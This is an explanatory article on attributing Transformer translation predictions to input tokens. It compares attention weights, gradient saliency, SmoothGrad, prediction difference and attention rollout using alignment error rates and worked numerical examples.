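# Beyond Attention Weights: Attributing Transformer Predictions to Input Tokens, with Evidence from Machine Translation

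## How a Transformer translates and what an attribution is

Input attribution means scoring each part of a language model's input by how much it contributed to a particular output. When a system translates German into English, for example, the scores describe how much its choice of an English word depended on each German word and on the English already written. Neural machine translation, in which a single neural network translates a sentence from one language into another, is convenient for studying attribution because people can mark by hand which words of a translation correspond to which words of the original.

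Most current translation systems are Transformers, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. Its central operation, attention, produces numbers between 0 and 1 that many researchers interpret as attributions. Other researchers disputed this interpretation in 2019, and several groups have since developed other attribution methods, which differ mainly in how much of the network's computation they include.

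### One token at a time

A Transformer might translate the German sentence *Sie hat das Buch gelesen* (word for word, "she has the book read") as *She read the book*. It operates on tokens, which are words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. The English-German system of Vaswani and colleagues used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens, shared between the two languages. Rare words are split into several tokens, but in this example each word counts as one token.

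The network has two halves. The encoder turns the source sentence into one vector per token. The decoder then produces the translation token by token, and at each step it has two inputs: the encoder's vectors and the target prefix, which is the part of the translation already produced. With $x$ for the source sentence and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the target tokens, the probability of a whole translation is a product:

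$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

*Neural Machine Translation* (Stahlberg, 2019), a survey of the field, describes this factorization as common to all neural translation models of the time. Suppose the model assigns 0.9 to *She*, 0.3 to *read* after *She*, 0.8 to *the*, 0.8 to *book* and 0.9 to the end-of-sentence marker. The translation then has probability 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.16. The value for *read* is low because *She has read the book* is also a good translation, and the model might assign 0.6 to *has* at that point.

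### Inside one layer

Each source token enters the encoder as a vector of 512 numbers (in the original system), to which the network adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Six layers of identical structure then update these vectors in turn. Write $x_i$ for the vector of token $i$ as it enters a layer. The layer multiplies $x_i$ by three learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, and obtains a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The query of one token and the key of another fix how heavily the second token's value counts when the layer updates the first:

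$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention weight. The exponential formula, called the softmax, ensures that the weights are positive and sum to 1.

Suppose the layer is updating *hat*, and the scaled products of its query with the keys of *Sie*, *hat*, *das*, *Buch* and *gelesen* are 0, 1, 0, 0 and 2. The softmax turns them into weights of about 0.08, 0.21, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.56. More than half of the weight falls on *gelesen*, the participle that completes the verb.

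A layer does this eight times in parallel. Each of the eight heads has its own matrices and works with shorter vectors of 64 numbers. The network joins the heads' results end to end and multiplies them by an output matrix, which, as Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, write it out, amounts to a sum over heads:

$$\mathrm{MHA}_i = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h z_i^h + b_O$$

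So the encoder has 48 attention weights for the ordered pair *hat* and *gelesen*, eight in each of its six layers.

The layer next adds the token's incoming vector to the result. This is the residual connection, and it carries $x_i$ forward whatever the attention weights are. Layer normalization follows:

$$\tilde{x}_i = \mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{MHA}_i + x_i), \qquad \mathrm{LN}(u) = \frac{u - \mu(u)}{\sigma(u)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

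Layer normalization subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, then multiplies each entry by a learned factor and adds a learned offset. With factors of 1 and offsets of 0, the vectors (3, 1) and (30, 10) both become (1, −1). Multi-head attention, the residual connection and layer normalization make up the attention block.

The last part of the layer is a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately:

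$$\mathrm{FFN}(u) = \max(0,\, uW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

The maximum sets negative entries to zero, which makes this step non-linear, so its output for a sum of two vectors generally differs from the sum of its outputs for each. The layer ends with a second residual connection and a second normalization. The feed-forward network is the largest part of the layer. In the original dimensions (512 numbers in, 2,048 in the middle, 512 out), its two matrices hold about 2.1 million entries, compared with about 1.05 million in all the query, key, value and output matrices of the eight heads.

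### The decoder and cross-attention

A decoder layer has the same parts plus cross-attention, which follows self-attention and lets the decoder take in the source sentence. The decoder's self-attention runs over the target prefix only, because a mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, so their weights are zero. In cross-attention, the queries come from the decoder, and the keys and values come from the encoder's final vectors. When the model is about to produce *book*, each cross-attention head assigns one weight to each of the five German tokens.

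These weights look the most like a dictionary. Stahlberg prints a matrix of such weights for *history is a great teacher* and its German translation, in which *is* receives a high weight at the step that produces *ist*. The matrix comes from a system that used an older form of attention and had not been trained to align words.

The residual connection around cross-attention adds the output of the decoder's self-attention block, which derives from the target prefix, to the output of cross-attention, which derives from the source. From this point on, a single vector contains information from both. After the last decoder layer, a linear map and a softmax turn the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

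### Attribution

In *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019) state the attribution question formally: which of the source tokens $s_0, \dots, s_{I-1}$ contributed most to a trained model's prediction of target token $t_j$? Ferrando and colleagues extend the question to the target prefix. A full attribution for *book* therefore has eight scores, five for the German tokens and three for *She*, *read* and *the*.

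Under this definition, the scores belong to a particular output. After *She*, the model could continue with *has* or *read*. A person would link *has* to *hat* and *read* mainly to *gelesen*, and Ding and colleagues argue that a good attribution method should give different answers for the two, even for a word that the model would not have ranked first. The definition also assumes that the contributions of tokens are to some degree separable, since one number per token would not make sense otherwise. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) lists this among the premises that the field relies on without having established them. In German, *hat* and *gelesen* express the past tense jointly, and it is unclear how to divide the credit for the English past tense between them.

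### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two standards that researchers had often confused. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would judge its answers better because the highlights look sensible only when the answer is right, but the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

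In the German example, any bilingual reader would link *book* to *Buch*, so an attribution that puts 0.9 on *Buch* is highly plausible. But *She read the* is also a strong cue for *book* in English, and a model might rely on it so heavily that its prediction hardly changes when *Buch* is missing. For that model, the plausible attribution is unfaithful. A faithful one would put most of its score on the English word *read*, which would look like a mistake to a human annotator. Ferrando and colleagues warn that faithful explanations and human-like alignments do not imply one another.

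Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgments and labels should not be used to test faithfulness, since they measure what people think the model should have done. They also call for measuring faithfulness by degree rather than as yes or no, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something. How to measure those degrees is unsettled. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls faithfulness an open validation problem because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, and the available proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

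### Forced decoding

Human alignments apply only to the sentence pairs that were annotated. If annotators aligned *She read the book* and the model produces *She has read the book*, their links no longer fit. Forced decoding avoids this mismatch. At each step, the researcher feeds the model the annotated translation so far as its target prefix, regardless of what the model would have produced, and records the probability and attribution of the next token in that translation. In the example, the second step records the attribution for *read*, which has a probability of 0.3, and the third step starts from *She read*.

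The drawback, as Ding and colleagues point out, is that the model may have to account for words to which it assigns very low probability, which makes the resulting alignments noisy. They also tried free decoding, in which the model produces its own translation. No human alignment exists for that text, so they ran automatic alignment tools in both directions and used the result as the reference. Both approaches are still in use. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) computed attributions for both human reference translations and the model's own output.

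### Agreement with human alignments

To compare attributions with human links, researchers usually align each target word with the source word that has the highest score, as in *Neural Machine Translation with Supervised Attention* (2016). When words consist of several tokens, a common rule links two words if any of their tokens are linked, as stated in *Accurate Online Posterior Alignments for Principled Lexically-Constrained Decoding* (2022). Researchers must also choose which decoding step's scores to use, because a target word such as *book* is the decoder's output at one step and its input at the next. Most early work used the output step, while *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation* (2020) proposed the input step.

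The standard score is the alignment error rate (AER), which *SpeechAlign* (2023) traces to Och and Ney. Annotators mark unambiguous links as sure ($S$) and debatable ones as possible; the set $P$ contains both kinds. For an extracted alignment $A$,

$$\mathrm{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

Lower is better. Suppose annotators and a method produced these links:

| English word | Human links | Extracted link |
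|---|---|---|
| She | Sie (sure) | Sie |
| read | gelesen (sure), hat (possible) | hat |
| the | das (sure) | Buch |
| book | Buch (sure) | Buch |

There are four extracted links and four sure links. Two of the extracted links are sure and three are at least possible, so AER = 1 − (2 + 3)/(4 + 4) = 0.375, which papers usually report as 37.5.

The treatment of possible links changes the AER. Without them, the same extraction has an AER of 1 − (2 + 2)/8 = 0.5. *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography* (2026) shows that AER then equals one minus the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) notes that researchers often count possible links as sure, which here gives an AER of 1 − (3 + 3)/9, about 0.33. AER scores are comparable only if they use the same convention and test set. For German and English, Ding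 and colleagues and Ferrando and colleagues both use the same 508 hand-aligned sentence pairs.

AER measures plausibility only partially. Human word alignments do not link *book* to *She* or *read*, so AER cannot assess scores on the target prefix. It also skips words that annotators left unaligned, such as *as a result* in one Chinese-English example. According to *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation* (2020), such words made up between 4.7% and 9.2% of the target words in three test sets.

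### Removing tokens

Tests of faithfulness usually change the input and watch the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, define two such measures. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class $j$, and let $r$ be the tokens that the explanation ranks highest:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

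Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability after removing the top tokens, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those tokens, so lower is better. In translation, the predicted token takes the place of the class.

In the earlier example, the model produces *book* with probability 0.80 and relies on the English prefix. If the probability is 0.72 without *Buch* and 0.15 with *Buch* alone, the attribution that ranks *Buch* first has a comprehensiveness of 0.08 and a sufficiency of 0.65, both poor. If the probability is 0.25 without *read* and 0.70 with *read* alone, the attribution that ranks *read* first has a comprehensiveness of 0.55 and a sufficiency of 0.10. The second attribution scores better on both measures, although a human annotator would have rejected it.

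Real classifiers show the same split. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared gradient scores, which measure how small changes in the input alter the output, with scores from LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. Gradient scores agreed better with the passages people had marked, at 0.385 out of 1, against 0.280 for LIME, which was barely above the 0.259 of random scores. But removing LIME's top tokens lowered the classifier's probability more, by 0.187, against 0.142 for the top tokens by gradient score.

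Both measures depend on how many tokens count as "top". AOPC, short for area over the perturbation curve, deals with this by varying the number, and it has two versions in this literature. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, fix a share $K$ of tokens, replace them with a mask token and average the fall in the predicted class's probability over $N$ test examples:

$$\mathrm{AOPC}(K) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,p(\hat{y} \mid x_i) - p(\hat{y} \mid \tilde{x}_i^{(K)})\,\right]$$

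With $K$ = 25%, we remove two of the eight tokens used to predict *book*. If the probability falls by 0.60 in this example, falls by 0.20 in a second, and rises by 0.05 in a third, AOPC(25) is (0.60 + 0.20 − 0.05)/3 = 0.25. Modarressi and colleagues repeat this for several values of $K$ and report the mean.

For each example, DeYoung and colleagues average the falls after removing the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens, together with a starting point where nothing is removed. If the falls are 0.02, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60, and the starting point counts as 0, the average is 1.32/6 = 0.22. They average sufficiency in the same way. The two versions use different shares of tokens, and one masks tokens while the other deletes them, so their values are not interchangeable. Both also produce texts unlike those the model met in training, a weakness that later work had to address.

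### The place of the attention weight

An attention weight is one intermediate number in this computation. Given the vectors that enter an encoder layer, it depends only on $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which hold a sixth of the entries in that layer's matrices. In the decoder, the attention weights at the second step are computed before the output layer assigns any probability to *has* or *read*. Which of the Transformer's other computations does an attention weight not reflect, and would including them change which tokens receive the credit?

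## 2019–2020: doubts about attention weights and the first replacements

The dispute over attention weights began with text classifiers, most of which were not Transformers. The usual model was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector (the hidden state) for each word. A single attention layer assigns one weight to each hidden state, and a classifier makes its prediction from the weighted sum. Because each word had only one weight, researchers could shade the high-weight words in a film review and present them as the reason for the model's prediction.

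### Attention compared with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested two predictions that follow if such shading is faithful. Attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different attention weights should produce different outputs. The tests covered sentiment, news topics, medical records, question answering and inference between sentences.

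To test the first prediction, they ranked the words of each text in three ways: by attention weight, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when they deleted the word (leave-one-out). They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The LSTM's average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37 on IMDB film reviews and at most 0.47 on any dataset. On messages about hockey and baseball, it was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed considerably better with each other on almost every dataset.

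When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the average τ between attention and gradients rose to about 0.65 on the film reviews and 0.81 on a task about types of anemia. Their explanation is that an LSTM's hidden state for a word may contain information from every other word in the text, so a high weight on that state need not mean the word itself mattered.

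To test the second prediction, they kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the weights. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and they also searched for "adversarial" weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the original weights emphasized *waste* and the adversarial weights emphasized *was*, yet the model's output was 0.01 both times. For many texts in most datasets, they found very different weights that gave nearly the same output. The main exception was texts about patients whom the model classified as diabetic. In these texts, a few indicative words seem to determine the prediction, and moving attention away from them changed it.

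For example, suppose the classifier's last layer converts the hidden states of three words into scores of 2, 2 and −1. Attention weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a weighted total of 1.7, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The first set puts the most weight on the first word and the second set on the second word, but the prediction is the same.

### Removing attention weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test, asking only whether attention weights correctly rank the hidden states that enter the attention layer, whatever those states contain. In classifiers trained to predict question topics and review ratings, they set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and checked whether the predicted class changed.

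Removing the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, but in the vast majority of texts the predicted class stayed the same. Serrano and Smith therefore removed weights one after another until the class changed, reasoning that a good ranking should need few removals. They compared attention's order with a random order and with an order based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight.

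The attention order often did better than the random order but clearly worse than the gradient order. Sixteen models had encoders that mixed information between words or sentences. In ten of them, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts on which the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those on which the attention order needed fewer by at least 1.6 to 1.

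The encoder mattered here too. Models with convolutional encoders, which mix each word only with its near neighbours, changed their predictions after far fewer removals than models with recurrent encoders. In models without an encoder, attention was about as good a guide as the gradient, or better. These results support Jain and Wallace's explanation and suggest that attention may be a poor guide in Transformers, which mix tokens in every layer. But Serrano and Smith did not test Transformers, and they caution that multi-head attention and self-attention might behave differently.

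### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the adversarial weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had bypassed those parameters and chosen new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation need not be the only possible one. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and many different weightings of their hidden states can give the same yes-or-no answer.

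They proposed four tests and ran them on binary LSTM classifiers. In the first, they trained models with equal weights on all words. The F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News, a dataset of news articles, and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the hockey and baseball messages. They concluded that these datasets cannot be used to settle the dispute because the models hardly need attention to classify them. On the diabetes dataset, the score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

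The second test measured how much attention varies between ordinary training runs, using eight models that differed only in their random starting values. For patients without diabetes, the attention weights already differed a good deal between runs, which made Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights look less remarkable. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews, the weights were surprisingly stable.

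In the third test, they took the LSTM's attention weights and imposed them on a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. If the weights are arbitrary, they should not help this network. The fourth test was to train a complete adversarial model, with one set of parameters for all texts, by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

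TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' output probabilities, and KL measures how far the adversary's attention weights $\alpha_a$ are from the original model's weights $\alpha_b$. Minimizing the loss keeps the predictions close while pushing the attention weights apart, and $\lambda$ controls the trade-off.

The adversarial training worked. On IMDB, one adversary had an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original model, and its output probabilities differed by only 0.014 on average. Its attention weights had a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.405 from the originals, on a scale that ends at about 0.69. Even so, Jain and Wallace's method had greatly exaggerated how freely the weights could move. Adversarial weights were also poor guides for the simpler network, as its F1 scores show:

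| Weights imposed on the simpler network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Weights from the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights therefore carry information about which words matter for the task. This does not establish that the LSTM itself relied on those words, since another network's success with the weights is only indirect evidence about the LSTM. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the adversaries they found should concern anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from attention. They defend attention mainly as a source of plausible explanations.

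In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), Pruthi and colleagues showed how far plausibility and faithfulness can diverge. They trained models to put little attention on chosen words that the models still used to make predictions. People found the resulting attention maps more believable than those from an adversary like Wiegreffe and Pinter's.

It is doubtful that these findings carry over well to translation. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same kind of adversary failed to produce different attention weights when trained for question answering and sentence inference. Vashishth and colleagues had argued in 2019 that attention matters less in classifying a single text than in tasks with two sequences. Random attention weights barely affect a text classifier, whereas equal weights make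 a translation system much worse.

### Gradients as an alternative

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, questioned why researchers were using attention to explain predictions. Most of the work in the dispute aimed to find the input words most relevant to a prediction, usually for a developer who needs a faithful answer. Saliency methods are designed to do this. They usually account for the whole computation from the input embeddings to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one point in the middle, where the vectors may already contain information from other words. Jain and Wallace had even used gradients to judge attention, which raises the question of why researchers would not use the gradients directly.

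Attention weights and gradients both take little compute to obtain. Gradients need one forward and one backward pass through the network and, in common software, one line of code. Bastings and Filippova accept that attention's role inside a model is worth studying in its own right, and that attention could be a useful explanation for a different user or purpose.

Three gradient methods recur in later work. Let $x_i$ be the embedding of token $i$, the vector that represents it at the input, and let $f_c$ be the model's output for class $c$. In translation, $f_c$ is the probability or score of one target token. The simplest method takes the length of the gradient:

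$$s_i = \left\lVert \nabla_{x_i} f_c \right\rVert_2$$

This is gradient saliency, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the embedding. The second method, input × gradient, takes the dot product of the gradient with the embedding:

$$s_i = \nabla_{x_i} f_c \cdot x_i$$

Suppose one token has the embedding (1, −1) and the gradient (3, 4), and another has the embedding (2, 1) and the gradient (1, 0). Gradient saliency, the length of the gradient, is 5 for the first token and 1 for the second, so the first ranks higher. Input × gradient gives them −1 and 2, so the second ranks higher, and the negative score means the first token counts against the output. Bastings and Filippova prefer to call the gradient's length "sensitivity" and to reserve "saliency" for scores like input × gradient, because a model can be sensitive to a token whose embedding contributes little.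 Many papers use "saliency" for both.

Both methods fail when the output has levelled off. For example, two tokens might have one-number embeddings, $x_1 = 1.5$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, and the function might be $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$. The sum is 2, which is above the limit of 1, so a small change to either embedding doesn't change the output. Both gradients are 0, so both methods give both tokens a score of 0, even though the output would drop from 1 to 0 if both embeddings were 0.

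Integrated gradients address this by averaging gradients along a path from a neutral baseline $b$ (all zeros, for example) to the real input:

$$s_i = (x_i - b_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} f_c\!\left(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - b)\right)$$

In the example, with a baseline of zero, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. As the number of steps $m$ grows, the average approaches 0.5, and the scores approach 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. These limits add up to 1, the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline. With only five steps, the scores are 0.6 and 0.2, so the method needs enough steps to be accurate. Different baselines can also give different scores.

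Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that these methods have limits. Some saliency methods have proved unreliable in tests, and one score per token cannot show how tokens interact.

### Noisy alignments in translation

In translation, researchers had doubted attention since at least 2017. Koehn and Knowles pointed out in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) that a system translating a verb may also attend to its subject and object, because they help disambiguate it. Ghader and Monz asked in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017) whether departures from word alignment are errors or desirable behaviour. Both studies used recurrent systems, and transformers made the problem harder because they have many heads and layers to choose from.

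Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation*, measured the AER of cross-attention in each decoder layer, adding up the weights of all heads. For comparison, they aligned words using only pointwise mutual information, a statistic of how much more often two words occur together in the training data than chance would predict. This baseline had an AER of 65.66 for Chinese-English and 52.95 for German-English. A Transformer with six decoder layers gave these results:

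| Decoder layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-English | 73.29 | 52.66 | 45.22 | 51.19 | 86.92 | 92.13 |
| German-English | 88.41 | 72.11 | 56.68 | 53.98 | 82.40 | 93.97 |

The middle layers performed best and the last layer worst. For German-English, even the best layer was slightly worse than the word statistics. A Transformer with a single decoder layer did better on this language pair, with an AER of 48.55, but a model of that depth translates less well. For Chinese-English, its BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, was 36.51, compared with 46.95 for six layers.

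Ding and colleagues averaged the heads of their Transformer's final layer and got an alignment error rate (AER) of 53.4 for German-English, much lower than the 93.97 that Li and colleagues found for the final layer of theirs. The error rate of final-layer attention therefore varies between systems, and anyone who reads alignments from a new one would have to check which layer to use.

### Prediction difference

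Li and colleagues' remedy was to remove a source word and see how much the probability of the target word falls. For target word $y_i$ and source word $x_j$, the prediction difference is

$$R(y_i, x_j) = P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x) - P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x_{(j,0)})$$

where $x_{(j,0)}$ is the source sentence with the embedding of word $j$ set to zero. In the earlier example, where the probability of *book* falls from 0.80 to 0.72 without *Buch*, $R$ is 0.08. The aligned word is the source word with the largest $R$.

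They also tried a more careful version, which replaces the source word with random words from the training data and averages the results. The AER for Chinese-English was 44.92 with one random word and 41.73 with 50. Zeroing the embedding gave 41.77 with a small fraction of the computation. They suggest that zeroing works so well because the model was trained with dropout, which randomly sets numbers in the network to zero, and had therefore learned to handle missing values.

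For German-English, prediction difference had an AER of 42.81, about 11 points better than the best attention layer. The statistical alignment tool fast-align still did much better, with an AER of 36.57 for Chinese-English and 26.58 for German-English.

Part of that gap comes from the target prefix. Li and colleagues applied the same test to earlier target words and grouped the translated words by whether the most influential word was in the source or in the prefix. About 70% depended most on a source word, and for these the AER of prediction difference for German-English was 33.86. For the other 30% it was 65.24. If a model produces *the* mainly because of the English words before it, no German word has a strong effect, and the source word with the largest $R$ may be nearly arbitrary. A high AER for such words is therefore weak evidence against the method. Fast-align also had a higher AER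 on these words, 38.48 compared with 22.56 for the first group, so they are probably harder to align in general.

### Smoothed gradients

Ding and colleagues used gradients instead. To represent the presence of a source word, they multiplied its embedding by a number $z$, equal to 1, and asked how the probability of the target word changes with $z$. By the chain rule, this derivative is the gradient with respect to the embedding multiplied by the embedding, a score known as input × gradient. Unlike an attention weight, this score can differ between *has* and *read*.

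On its own, the method failed badly for Transformers. For German-English, its AER was 77.7, much worse than attention. Ding and colleagues blamed the network's strong non-linearity, which makes the gradient at one point a poor guide to the function's wider behaviour, and the levelling-off that integrated gradients were designed to handle. They turned to SmoothGrad, a technique from computer vision that adds random noise to the input several times and averages the scores:

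$$\bar{s}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} s_i(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The AER fell to 36.4 with 30 noisy copies of the embeddings and $\sigma = 0.15$. The table gives the German-English results for a Transformer, an LSTM and a convolutional system. "Gradient size" is an older score that averages the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

| Method | Convolutional | LSTM | Transformer |
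|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 38.5 | 42.8 | 53.4 |
| Attention, smoothed | 40.2 | 47.3 | 55.8 |
| Gradient size | 39.0 | 41.0 | 51.1 |
| Gradient size, smoothed | 40.7 | 39.4 | 36.4 |
| Input × gradient | 33.1 | 47.5 | 77.7 |
| Input × gradient, smoothed | 27.3 | 31.4 | 36.4 |

Smoothing made attention slightly worse, so the noise alone does not explain the improvement. The noise settings were chosen on 30 sentences from the German-English test set that remained in the evaluation, which may make the Transformer's AER of 36.4 look slightly better than it should. With the same settings, however, the AER fell from 48.7 with attention to 25.9 for French-English, and from 51.6 to 41.2 for Romanian-English.

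Ding and colleagues prefer input × gradient to gradient size because it has a sign. In one German sentence, the reference translation left out *nur* ("only"). Gradient size linked *nur* strongly to the English word *should*, while input × gradient gave the pair a large negative score, which rules out an alignment. The sign clearly helps in the convolutional and LSTM systems. In the Transformer, the smoothed versions of the two methods tie at 36.4, and gradient size is slightly better for some other language pairs, so most of the Transformer's improvement comes from the smoothing.

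Both groups found that a Transformer holds much better information about word correspondences than its raw attention weights show. Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2019), in *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment*, obtained good alignments by changing the model. They added a component that predicts the next word from the encoder's output alone, and optimized its attention for each target word. Kobayashi and colleagues later improved alignments from the existing attention layers by also accounting for the vectors that the weights multiply.

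A lower AER does not make a method more faithful. Prediction difference has a better claim to faithfulness than fast-align, because it measures an actual effect on the translation model's output, while fast-align does not use the model. Yet for German-English, prediction difference agrees less well with human alignments. Ding and colleagues themselves advise against using word alignment as a benchmark for saliency methods, because alignments are ambiguous. They recommend simpler tasks with a clear right answer, such as choosing between a singular and a plural verb.

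### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, used the same task but kept attention weights and tried to correct for the mixing of tokens. In the upper layers of a Transformer, a weight applies to a vector that already combines several input tokens. If we know how the lower layers combined them, we can trace the weight back to the input.

Let $A$ be a layer's matrix of attention weights, averaged over its heads, with one row for each token that the layer updates. Let $V_l$ hold the token vectors that enter layer $l$, one per row. Abnar and Zuidema approximate the layer by its attention and its residual connection:

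$$V_{l+1} = V_l + A V_l = (A + I)\,V_l$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection. Each row of $A$ sums to 1, and so does each row of $I$, so the rows of $A + I$ sum to 2. Dividing by 2 turns them back into shares:

$$\hat{A} = 0.5A + 0.5I$$

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices, with the upper layers on the left:

$$R = \hat{A}_L \hat{A}_{L-1} \cdots \hat{A}_1$$

Entry $(i, j)$ of $R$ is the share of input token $j$ in the final vector of token $i$. Take two tokens and two layers with these attention weights:

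$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.6 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Averaging each with the identity matrix gives

$$\hat{A}_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & 0.05 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A}_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first token's final vector can receive information from input token 1 along two paths. One stays in the first position and contributes 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665. The other passes through the second position and contributes 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, for a total of 0.785. For input token 2, the total is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.215. The second layer's raw weights are 0.4 for token 1 and 0.6 for token 2, but rollout gives token 1 more than three times the score of token 2, because the residual connections preserve token 1 in its own position and the first layer copies much of it into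 the second position.

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the entries of $\hat{A}$ as pipe capacities and computes the largest amount that can flow between a final vector and an input token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, token 1 receives 0.7 + 0.3 = 1 and token 2 receives 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.35. For long texts, flow takes much longer to compute than rollout.

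Both methods were tested on a six-layer Transformer encoder trained to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. Each input token was replaced in turn with an "unknown" token, and the effects on the probability of the right answer were compared with the attention scores by rank correlation. At the last layer, over 2,000 sentences, the average correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. With gradients in place of token replacement, the correlations were 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61.

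The advantage of rollout and flow over raw attention nearly vanished on DistilBERT, a pre-trained Transformer, in a sentiment task. Over only 100 sentences, the correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Chefer and colleagues noted in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) that the two methods were compared only with raw attention. The experiments show that rollout improves on attention in one small model, but not how it compares with input × gradient or integrated gradients.

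In a decoder, rollout favours the first tokens of a text because the self-attention mask lets them take part in more paths. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for this before applying either method to a decoder. *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) extended attention flow to translation, tracing it from the decoder's layers back to the source words.

Rollout makes two assumptions. The first is that the residual connection accounts for exactly half of every token's new vector in every layer. This may be false, because the residual vector can be much longer or shorter than the attention vector. If the residual connection's true share were 0.9, the first row in the example would be 0.935 and 0.065 instead of 0.785 and 0.215.

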